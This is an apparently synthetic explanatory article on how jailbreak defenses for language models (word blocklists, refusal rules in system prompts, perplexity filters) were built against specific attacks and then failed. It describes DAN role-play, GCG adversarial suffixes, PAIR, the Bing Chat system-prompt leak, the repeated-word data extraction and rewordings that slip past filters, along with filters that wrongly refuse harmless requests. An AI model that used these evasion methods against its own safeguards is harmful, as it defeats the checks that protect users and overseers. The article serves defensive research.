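# Jailbreak defenses built against one kind of attack, and how quickly they failed

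## How jailbreaks and their defenses are tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks began to spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers and researchers responded with defenses aimed at visible traits the latest attacks shared, such as certain words, runs of gibberish or a familiar script. They blocked the words, filtered out the gibberish, reworded or scrambled incoming prompts, and trained models on collections of recorded attacks. Many of these defenses stopped nearly every attack in their original tests but very few once attackers dropped the targeted trait. Much of that gap comes from how people test defenses.

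### Safety training and refusals

A developer first trains a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet. The model picks up knowledge this way that the developer would rather not offer to everyone. A second round of training follows. In the version that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, the developer fine-tunes the model on good sample answers, collects human judgments about which answers are better, and then rewards the model for giving the kind of answers people preferred. That last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Safety training is the part of this second round that concerns harm, and its visible result is the refusal, a short reply in which the model apologizes and declines.

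Refusals work fairly well against people who ask directly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. But safety training mostly affects when a model uses its knowledge, and doesn't remove that knowledge.

Wei and colleagues describe a jailbreak attack in terms of two prompts: P, a request that the model refuses, and P′, an altered version that the attacker submits to try to get an on-topic answer to P. They give two reasons why such attacks often succeed. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal look like disobedience or an implausible continuation. The second, mismatched generalization, is that the original training covers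 a far wider range of text than the safety training does, so the model can respond to requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Attacks built on these ideas succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety testing, even though requests of this kind had shaped the safety training.

Mismatched generalization is also a problem for add-on defenses. A filter is fitted to past attacks, but the model behind it can process a much wider range of prompts.

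Most of the jailbreaks in this history belong to three attack families. The first is role-play prompts, which people write by hand to cast the model as a character who never refuses. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was the best-known early example. In the tests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), stock-persona prompts did worse on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 than the undisguised harmful request, probably because developers had trained against them. The second family uses adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that a program finds by automated search and that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to a request. In the third family, a second language model drafts a prompt and revises it after receiving the target model's answer. The standard example is PAIR, introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023).

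Role-play prompts and model-written prompts are both meaning-level attacks, written in ordinary language. Because suffixes rely on odd characters instead, a filter that catches every suffix can miss all other attacks.

### GCG and its cost

Adversarial suffixes became widely known in July 2023, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a search method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The search runs on an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. It starts from a filler string and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the probability that the model's reply will open with a phrase agreeing to the request. It targets only this opening because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The search doesn't favor readable text, so the resulting suffix looks like gibberish.

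The search can also fit a single suffix to many requests. Using 25 harmful requests, it found one suffix that worked on the open model Vicuna-7B for 98% of 100 new requests, and another that worked on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for 84%. Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes from open models on closed commercial ones, which is called a transfer attack because the attacker builds it against one system and uses it on another. They tried several suffixes per request and counted a success if any of them worked. By that measure, they got harmful answers to 86.6% of 388 requests from GPT-3.5, 46.9% from GPT-4 and 2.1% from Claude 2. They suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

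The GCG search takes a lot of computation. For a suffix of 20 tokens, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and tested 512 candidate strings at each step, or 256,000 queries on a single model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) puts a two-model search at 513,000 evaluations and estimates that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

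In September 2023, Jain and colleagues had reasonable grounds to hope that a defense could deter real attackers without being unbreakable. Finding a single string could take hours on several GPUs, so a defense that multiplied the work again might make attacks impractical. Text is also harder to optimize than images, because a program can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only swap one token for another. A search that already has trouble finding a working string is unlikely to meet a second requirement too, such as getting past a filter. When Jain and colleagues added low perplexity (roughly, text that a language model rates as likely) to GCG's objective, the search mostly failed to satisfy both requirements. They did not claim that this would last, and the most important open question on their list was whether somebody could build much better optimizers for text.

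The argument had weak points even without better optimizers. An attacker has to run the 256,000 queries only once and can then reuse the suffix on other requests and other models. Also, only attacks that use gradient search need that many queries. PAIR, which appeared a month later, needed several dozen queries and no access to the target's internals. It succeeded on half of the test requests for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but struggled with Llama 2 and the Claude models.

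### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually score jailbreak attacks and defenses by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that *SoK* (2026) compared, 20 used only ASR to evaluate jailbreaks.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends a great deal on whether a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model judges the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in several ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave this attack an ASR of 96.0%. A language model with a more demanding scoring guide gave it 2.7%. The reason became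 clear when they read 50 answers selected from Vicuna, 31 of which just translated the request back into English. The strictest judge also varies by attack, so always choosing the one with the lowest numbers does not fix the problem. A trained classifier was far more generous than the language-model judge about the translations, but it found no successes for an attack that buries the request in layers of fiction, while the language-model judge found them in 37.3% of cases.

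The number of tries matters about as much. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

so a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak at all. In their main benchmark these bare requests had an ASR of zero. When they collected 100 answers to each, the language-model judge found a success for half of the requests, although incoherent and unrelated text turned up among the answers. The headline GCG figure for GPT-3.5 contains the same effect. The 86.6% came from several suffixes per request, and the best single short suffix reached 47.4%.

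Because testers have so many choices to make, published success rates for the same attack can differ widely. For GCG against Llama 2, the PAIR paper reports 2%, Nguyen and colleagues report 4%, 18% or 34%, depending on the judge, and the original GCG paper reports between 56% and 88% for harmful requests. All of these figures may be accurate, but comparing them can still be worthless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the problem to a medical study that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. For a defense, the informative comparison is between the same model with and without it, using the same requests, the same judge and the same number of tries.

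A filter that blocks every prompt has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so ASR has to be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that a filter wrongly flags. Jain and colleagues thought that dropping one harmless request in ten would be untenable. Much lower rates can still be a problem, because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. If one prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak, a filter with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 10,000 harmless prompts out of a million, and at most 1,000 jailbreaks.

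### What the attacker knows

Attackers also differ in their access to the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send prompts and collect answers. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. GCG needs white-box access to the model it uses for its search, but anyone can paste the finished suffix into a black-box chatbot.

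Researchers disagree about which attackers a defense should withstand. Jain and colleagues considered white-box robustness too high a bar for language models and proposed gray-box robustness as the practical goal. They pointed out that companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, and that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training, without a jailbreak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, start from the older assumption in computer security that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours should not count as secure.

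To evade a defense that targets a visible trait, an attacker only needs to know or guess which trait triggers the filter, and a few blocked prompts may reveal it.

A static evaluation tests a defense against a fixed set of attacks made before the defense existed. It takes few resources to run, and other people can repeat it exactly. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense. The same defense can perform very differently under the two kinds of testing.

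A developer has 100 harmful requests, each wrapped in a recorded jailbreak, and 92 of them work on the undefended model. All but one of the recorded prompts run to more than 300 words, so the developer installs a filter that rejects anything longer than that. In the static test the one short prompt gets through and works, for an ASR of 1%. Then somebody who has heard about the filter cuts the padding out of the other prompts. Now all 100 pass, and 90 of them work. The ASR is 90%, two points below having no defense at all. The model is the same in both tests, and so are the requests and the judge. The 1% was really a fact about the length of the recorded prompts. (The filter also turns away everyone who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, which neither ASR reveals.)

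Attacks that adapt to a defense can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses and found two with an attack success rate (ASR) as low as 1% against a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% under an adaptive search. Both were defenses against prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads. The typical gap may be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a group of prompt-injection defenses on one small model and reports an average ASR of 21.7% for the strongest fixed attack on each defense and 41.8% for the strongest adaptive one.

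### What image-classifier research had already learned

By 2023, this pattern was familiar from a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier mislabels them. Many people proposed defenses, and a small group of researchers kept breaking them.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten methods for detecting pictures altered to fool a classifier, from seven papers, and evaded all ten. They tested each method against an attacker who did not know about the detector and against one who knew everything about it. One detector, tested on images of handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the attacks by the unaware attacker. The informed attacker evaded it every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed with no detector. Six of the ten methods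 were much less effective than believed even against the unaware attacker, only because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack than the original papers had.

A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained a common way for a defense to look stronger than it is. Most attacks on classifiers follow a gradient, a calculation of which small change to the picture would most increase the classifier's error. Some defenses insert a step that makes this calculation useless, for example by adding randomness or an operation that has no gradient. The attack then fails and the defense's developers report success, though other search methods can still find altered pictures that fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven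 relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, by using a smooth approximation of the obstructing step when computing the gradient or by averaging over the randomness. The other two defenses used adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The better of these still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

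The amount of compute GCG needs had raised hopes for defenses, but a search for a jailbreak may fail either because no jailbreak exists or because the search method is unsuited to finding one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the same in both cases. Jain and colleagues cited the earlier research on images but thought text might turn out differently.

By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new image defenses against adaptive attacks, up from a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defenses that covered a range of strategies, and circumvented every one. Almost all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive evaluation, but the researchers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without working out how to change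 it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A published collection of these attacks therefore becomes a static test as soon as a new defense appears.

Image classifiers remain hard to defend. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still works in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

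Against image classifiers, automated search took little compute and worked better than anything a person could do by hand, so a good adaptive test only required the right code. Jailbreak defenses are harder to test because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, skilled people still routinely find jailbreaks where automated attacks have failed. An adaptive test therefore needs human attackers as well as optimizers, which makes it slow and expensive, and many researchers used fixed sets of old prompts instead. Nasr and colleagues judged in 2025 that adaptive testing of language-model defenses was in a worse state than image research had been ten years earlier. Stated opinion has since shifted. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, treats adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for any credible safety claim.

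## Blocking words and known strings

The simplest defense against jailbreaks is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or patterns. A program refuses any prompt that contains one of them. A blocklist needs no training and hardly any computing power, and a developer can add an entry within minutes of hearing about a bad prompt.

### Matching letters instead of meaning

The program first normalizes the prompt, which means reducing different spellings of the same thing to one form. It converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and collapses repeated spaces. It may also turn a zero back into the letter O. Then it compares the result with the list. If it finds a match, it returns a fixed refusal and the model never receives the prompt.

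Suppose a cinema doesn't want its website chatbot to reveal how films end, so it puts the word "ending" on a blocklist. A customer who types "What's the ENDING of the new thriller?" gets a refusal, as intended, but so does one who asks what time the late showing is ending. If the filter matches runs of letters rather than whole words, it also blocks questions about the vending machine. A customer who asks whether the detective survives still gets an answer, because the question doesn't contain the blocked word.

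Whole-word matching fixes the vending machine mistake. The other two are harder to fix, because the cinema wants to block questions based on their meaning and the program only compares letters. The cinema could add "survives" to the list, but then nobody could ask about the documentary on how wildlife survives in the Arctic, and a question about whether the detective is in the sequel would still pass.

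404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar" but accepted "Caesar" alone and produced pictures of a Roman leader. The same happened with Marcus Aurelius. A list of blocked full names would behave this way, though 404 Media found the blocking mysterious. The filter failed if Microsoft had some reason to keep Caesar out of its pictures; otherwise, it was refusing harmless requests.

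### Banned words in image generators

In early 2023 the image generator Midjourney was blocking anatomical words, including "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "urethra" and "cervix". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the ban as a temporary measure to stop people from making shocking or gory images. Midjourney also sometimes temporarily locked out users who tried one of the words.

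Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst in North Carolina, ran into the ban when she tried to make a fun picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. After Midjourney rejected the prompt, she looked for other banned words and sent her findings to MIT Technology Review, The Intercept (2023) reported. A ban on precise terms mostly affects people with innocent uses for them, because a biologist has only one ordinary word for the placenta, while someone trying to make pornography can try many other words.

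The Intercept also describes how two generators refused prompts about abortion. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 returned a message that the request might not follow its content policy. Midjourney's message named the banned word and warned against circumventing the filter. Midjourney's message is more helpful to an honest user because it explains what went wrong, but it also shows people trying to get around the filter which word to replace.

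The best-documented case is Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, which is built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent three months trying to get the company to deal with the tool's output, then wrote to its board and the Federal Trade Commission on March 6, 2024. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that he was particularly worried that the tool added harmful content to pictures when the user hadn't asked for it. Jones's example was the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced a sexualized picture of a woman.

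By March 8, Microsoft's AI image generator was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft had also added a warning that users could lose access after repeated violations. The tool also blocked the misspelling "pro choce", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

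A list of exact strings can't practically cover every misspelling. "Pro choice" has nine letters, and a single slip (dropping, adding or changing one letter, or swapping two neighbors) can produce 493 different misspellings, ignoring the space. A program can look for near matches instead, but it may then block harmless words, as the cinema's filter did, since "vending" and "sending" are both one letter away from "ending".

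After the change, Copilot blocked prompts for "a pro choice person" and "a pro life person", with a message that it sometimes blocked safe content by mistake. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes these blocks. When its writer typed just "automobile accident", Copilot blocked that too, but it didn't block the same words in a polite question. He tried each wording only once, and CNBC's reporters had got pictures from the bare phrase, so chance or a change to the filter may explain some of the difference. CNBC's results are more telling, because "automobile accident" still produced women in lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars, very nearly what Jones had complained about. CNBC could also still make crash scenes with pools of blood.

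Blocking more words wouldn't have solved this. "Pro choice" isn't a violent phrase, so any violence in the pictures came from what the model had learned to associate with it. A prompt filter can block the phrase, but the model will have the same associations when someone describes the subject in other words. Jones said that people who made images through ChatGPT didn't get the same harmful results, even though both products used OpenAI's model, because OpenAI had added different safeguards. He offered no measurements, and neither company published error rates with these changes. If he was right, though, better protection was available without a new model.

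### Asking the model to refuse

Developers also tried writing the rule into the system prompt, the text they place before the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. Nasr and colleagues date this practice to around the release of GPT-3.5, when developers noticed that a short extra instruction could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. Users quickly learned to override it by writing the opposite instruction.

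The much longer system prompt for Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, included an instruction to decline if a user asked for the rules or tried to change them, because they were "confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Microsoft presented the chatbot on a Tuesday in February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to reveal the rules, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Another student, Marvin von Hagen, got them a different way, by posing as a developer. By Friday Microsoft seemed to have fixed the leak, WinBuzzer (2023) reported, but Liu thought the changes were probably small and suspected there were still other ways around them.

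One advantage of a blocklist is that it runs outside the model, so a user can't override it with a prompt. A rule in the system prompt is text that the model processes along with the user's text, and when the two conflict, the model may follow the user's.

More elaborate instructions have the same weakness. Both prompt-injection defenses that did well against fixed attacks but failed against an adaptive search used such instructions. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, while the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. In a public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people found 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. Nasr and colleagues also tested RPO, a jailbreak defense that uses automated search to find the best wording for a protective prompt, and their attacks succeeded 98% of the time. The attacks that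 worked on models with these prompts did not differ measurably in type from those that worked on models without them.

### The suffixes of July 2023

The adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023 were easy to blocklist, because each was a fixed string that no ordinary user would type. The researchers had told the companies about their results before publication, and they warned on the project's website that some of the exact strings would probably stop working.

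They were right. About a week later, Information Age reported that the best-known example no longer worked on ChatGPT or Google's Bard. Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* reported that many published examples had stopped working.

It isn't clear how the companies did it. Google told SC Media that it was continuing to fine-tune Bard's safety classifier, a separate model for spotting bad prompts. OpenAI told the New York Times that it was consistently working to make its models more robust, and Anthropic told the newspaper that it was researching ways to stop such attacks (Metz, 2023). A plain string match, a retrained classifier or an update to the chatbot itself would each explain the result.

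However the strings were blocked, attackers could quickly replace them. Information Age reported that Zou and colleagues claimed to have generated thousands more, and Zico Kolter, one of the team, told Metz that people could make as many as they wanted in a short time. For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the team's public code for 50 hours on a single A100, a data-center GPU, and got 1,407 prompts covering 67 harmful requests, or about one every two minutes. They didn't check which prompts would jailbreak a commercial chatbot, and some still had only the harmless filler that the search starts from, so a working suffix takes longer to produce, perhaps much longer. But a developer has to learn about each string before blocking it, and the attacker can keep it private.

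Listing the strings in advance is hopeless. Vicuna, which Alon and Kamfonas used for the search, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token suffixes is

$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}.$$

Nobody knows what share of these suffixes would work, but even a tiny share would be far too many to list. A filter can instead target something the suffixes have in common, which is text that isn't made of known words. One defense in the benchmark JailbreakBench does this by deleting whatever isn't in a dictionary.

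### Exploits and vulnerabilities

The clearest account of what a blocklist fails to fix comes from a case that wasn't quite a jailbreak. On November 28, 2023, researchers including Nasr and Nicholas Carlini described how they got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data by asking it to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including personal contact details. The researchers extracted several megabytes of training data for about $200. In their most effective setup, more than 5% of the output consisted of word-for-word copies at least 50 tokens long.

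The attack got around the same kind of training, although nobody asked for harmful instructions. OpenAI had trained its models not to give out memorized text, and in standard tests ChatGPT seemed almost never to do so. The repeated-word prompt raised that rate about 150-fold.

The researchers used a distinction from computer security to explain why this would be hard to fix. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack on that flaw. They compared the problem to a website that builds database commands out of whatever its visitors type. A visitor can type text that the database will treat as a command to delete a table. A firewall that drops any message containing that command would stop this exploit. But the site would still pass visitors' text to the database as commands, so an attacker could type a different damaging command.

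The exploit against ChatGPT was a request to repeat a word, which a developer could block with a simple filter or train the model to refuse. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorized a good deal of its training data and that unusual input could make it stop behaving like the chatbot it was trained to be. The researchers expected that other exploits might use the same vulnerabilities but look nothing like theirs.

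Around the time of publication, OpenAI began filtering out prompts that repeated a single token many times, and ChatGPT started flagging requests to repeat words forever as possible violations of its rules, as described in 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report that Dropbox engineers tested the filter in January 2024 and found that it caught repetitions of one token but not of a sequence of tokens. On January 8, about six weeks after the filter was introduced, they got GPT-3.5 to reproduce passages from a software tool's documentation, and a day later they got GPT-4 to reproduce verses from Genesis. Dropbox reported the problem on January 24, and by January 29 OpenAI was blocking repeated sequences too.

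Breitenbach and Wood point out that the original filter matched the November paper's emphasis on single tokens. OpenAI had, in effect, blocked the published version of the attack. The wider filter improved on this by covering a class of repetitions, but the model had still memorized the same text.

The filter was still a reasonable response. OpenAI extended it within five days of Dropbox's report, whereas removing memorized text from a finished model, or training a new one that memorizes less, would have taken far longer. The researchers said the underlying flaws were much harder to understand and patch. Developers go wrong when they treat blocking an exploit as fixing the vulnerability. For jailbreaks, the vulnerability is the gap between what the model can respond to and what its safety training covers, and each blocklist entry closes only a tiny part of it.

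### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely publish their blocklists, so evidence about current use is mostly indirect. They still use written instructions as one of several defenses. In a paper on preventing child sexual abuse material, Microsoft lists system-prompt instructions to refuse requests for such material, along with automatic rewording of image prompts and penalties for users.

Filtering by name also seems to be common practice at Microsoft. In guidance for its employees that was online in January 2026, the company warns that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, will refuse to make a picture of Spider-Man swinging through a city, and suggests asking for a superhero in a red suit instead. Copilot also won't write a speech by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, but it offers to write one inspired by his leadership style. Microsoft doesn't explain whether a word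 list or a trained classifier blocks these requests, but in both examples, removing the name or changing how the prompt uses it is enough to get through.

Microsoft recommends rewording here, although a rewording that got a bomb recipe past the filter would be a failure. The company wants to avoid copying a protected character or attributing invented words to a real person, and in its view a generic superhero or an openly imitative speech does neither. A blocklist suits this job much better than it suits stopping jailbreaks, because the name is a large part of what the developer wants to keep out. In a request for dangerous instructions, the listed words are only a clue to what the user wants, and the user can choose others.

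## Perplexity filters against gibberish suffixes

GCG's suffixes all look unlike anything a person would type, and a program can measure that. In August and September 2023, one to two months after the GCG paper, two groups of researchers tested filters that score how predictable a prompt is and reject it if it is too unpredictable. Unlike a blocklist, which can stop an adversarial suffix only after somebody has found and reported it, such a filter can catch one that nobody has seen before.

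### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model processes text from left to right and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score a finished text, a program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then takes the negative logarithm of each probability. This is zero for a token the model was certain of, and it grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of these values:

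$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. Because of the exponential, a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary English. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a cutoff that suits one model may be useless with another.

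Suppose an attacker writes a request of 40 ordinary tokens, whose negative log-probabilities average 3, and adds a suffix of 20 tokens that average 9. The request on its own has a perplexity of $e^3$, or about 20. For the whole prompt, the average is

$$\frac{40\times 3+20\times 9}{60}=5,$$

and $e^5$ is about 148. If the filter's cutoff is 1,000, this prompt passes easily, although a third of it is gibberish. Had the request been 400 tokens long, the same suffix would have brought the perplexity to only about 27.

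A windowed filter avoids this dilution. It scores short stretches of the prompt separately and rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds the cutoff. A window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of $e^9$, about 8,100, however much ordinary text comes before it.

Measuring perplexity over short windows also picks up small oddities in innocent prompts. Suppose a 60-token question includes a foreign street name whose three tokens have an average negative log-likelihood of 14, while the rest average 3. The whole question has a perplexity of about 35, but a ten-token window containing the name reaches about 540. A developer who switches to windows therefore has to raise the cutoff or accept more false alarms.

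### Results against unmodified suffixes

Alon and Kamfonas scored prompts with GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the GCG code to generate 1,407 prompts and compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Excluding those that still had only the harmless filler, all were above 200.

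A plain cutoff still worked badly, because some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short. Others contained programming code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or a language other than English. "Continue" is a perfectly sensible thing to type in the middle of a conversation, but a model that gets the word without the conversation has no way to predict it. (For some one-word prompts, including "yes" and "thanks", the calculation returned no number at all.)

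GCG prompts are fairly long because they contain a complete request plus a suffix, while the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They used LightGBM, which learns a set of decision trees from labeled examples. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and, judging from the published scores, wrongly flagged only one or two of roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. It scored 94.2% on a combined measure that penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity cutoff of 1,000.

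The test set also contained 23 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4, and the classifier missed all of them. Better tuning would not have helped much, because these prompts were in ordinary language and their perplexity and length were in the same range as those of many harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas reported this and claimed success only against machine-made suffixes.

Jain and colleagues tested simpler filters in September 2023, along with paraphrasing and retokenization. They scored each prompt with the target model itself and set the cutoff at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, the list of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published with GCG. Every undisguised harmful request therefore passed. This is reasonable because the filter only has to detect the suffix, and the model's safety training is supposed to handle undisguised requests.

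On five open models, the whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts. The windowed version, which scored the prompt in chunks of ten tokens, let through none. Perplexity differed enough between requests with and without GCG suffixes to leave plenty of room for a cutoff. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), the AdvBench requests had perplexities between about 5.6 and 320, while most prompts from a GCG-based attack were above 6,000.

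### False alarms

Jain and colleagues also ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set used to compare chatbots. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on the scoring model. The windowed filter flagged 2.5% with ChatGLM and 16% with Guanaco.

This is hundreds of times worse than one or two in 26,000, and most of the difference probably comes from how each group set up its filter. AdvBench consists of short, grammatical English requests, so the highest perplexity among them is a strict limit for other users, who may want help with a spreadsheet formula or a line of Portuguese. Alon and Kamfonas trained their classifier on ordinary prompts from the same seven collections they tested it on, and two-thirds of those prompts came from a single collection. They listed the lack of data on how people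 use chatbots as a limitation. The rate on a live service might be quite different from either figure.

Jain and colleagues called the filter heavy-handed if used alone, but suggested two ways to keep false alarms from blocking odd but innocent questions. A developer could send flagged prompts through a second defense instead of discarding them, or use the flags as one clue in looking for malicious users.

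### Attackers who know about the filter

Alon and Kamfonas ran the GCG code with its default settings, so their attacks were not optimized for fluency. They noted that reconfiguring the search would probably lower the perplexities. Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to GCG's objective and tried several weights for it.

With a weight of 0.1 on fluency, the suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter almost every time. Only about 20% got past the windowed filter, and the attack had weakened so much that adding a suffix worked about as well as sending the harmful request alone. Any higher weight made the attack useless.

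But in a follow-up test, they shortened the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 and kept the same weight on fluency. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 32% to 52%, and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter rose from 17% to 32%. The first adaptive attack had therefore been far from the best one available, and there were many other settings to try.

There was also reason to expect perplexity to be harder to fool than the image detectors that had failed. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work on images of handwritten digits, where a model trained on nearly every kind of possible input was often good at spotting abnormal ones, even under attack. A large language model has been trained on a huge range of text, so it might have the same advantage.

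Jain and colleagues were unsure how long text optimizers would stay this weak, writing that this "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." If it did change, they expected the security of language models to become more like that of image classifiers.

### A filter that counts word pairs

The most thorough test of the question came a year later, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), which was first released in October 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The researchers mainly wanted to compare attacks fairly, and they used the filter to do so.

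A threat model defines what an attacker can do and what counts as success. Image researchers agreed early on a common one, in which the attacker may change a picture only by a small fixed amount. Jailbreak researchers had no equivalent, so the same table might list success rates for an attack that produced gibberish within minutes and one that produced fluent prose after hours of computing. Boreiko and colleagues proposed counting a jailbreak only if it passes a fixed perplexity filter, and also reporting how much computation the attack took.

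Their filter uses no neural network. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and program code. The probability of a token then depends only on the one before it:

$$P(w_i\mid w_{i-1})=\frac{C(w_{i-1},w_i)}{C(w_{i-1})},$$

where $C$ is the number of times the token or pair occurs. To avoid giving an unseen pair a probability of zero, they added one to the count of every pair. The filter calculates perplexity from these probabilities in a sliding window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window reaches 38,276.

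They chose this cutoff so that 99.9% of eight-token stretches of real text would pass. About the same share of complete prompts from a separate collection of ordinary instructions also passed. The cutoff is not comparable to the much lower one of 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas found best for GPT-2. A model that uses only the previous token predicts badly, so even normal text gets high scores.

A filter that counts token pairs needs only a lookup table, so it runs without a GPU. It gives a prompt the same score whichever model the attacker is targeting, and a developer can see exactly which pair caused a rejection. Longer sequences separated attacks from real text less well. Most sequences of five or six tokens are rare or absent even in a trillion tokens, so ordinary sentences start to look suspicious too.

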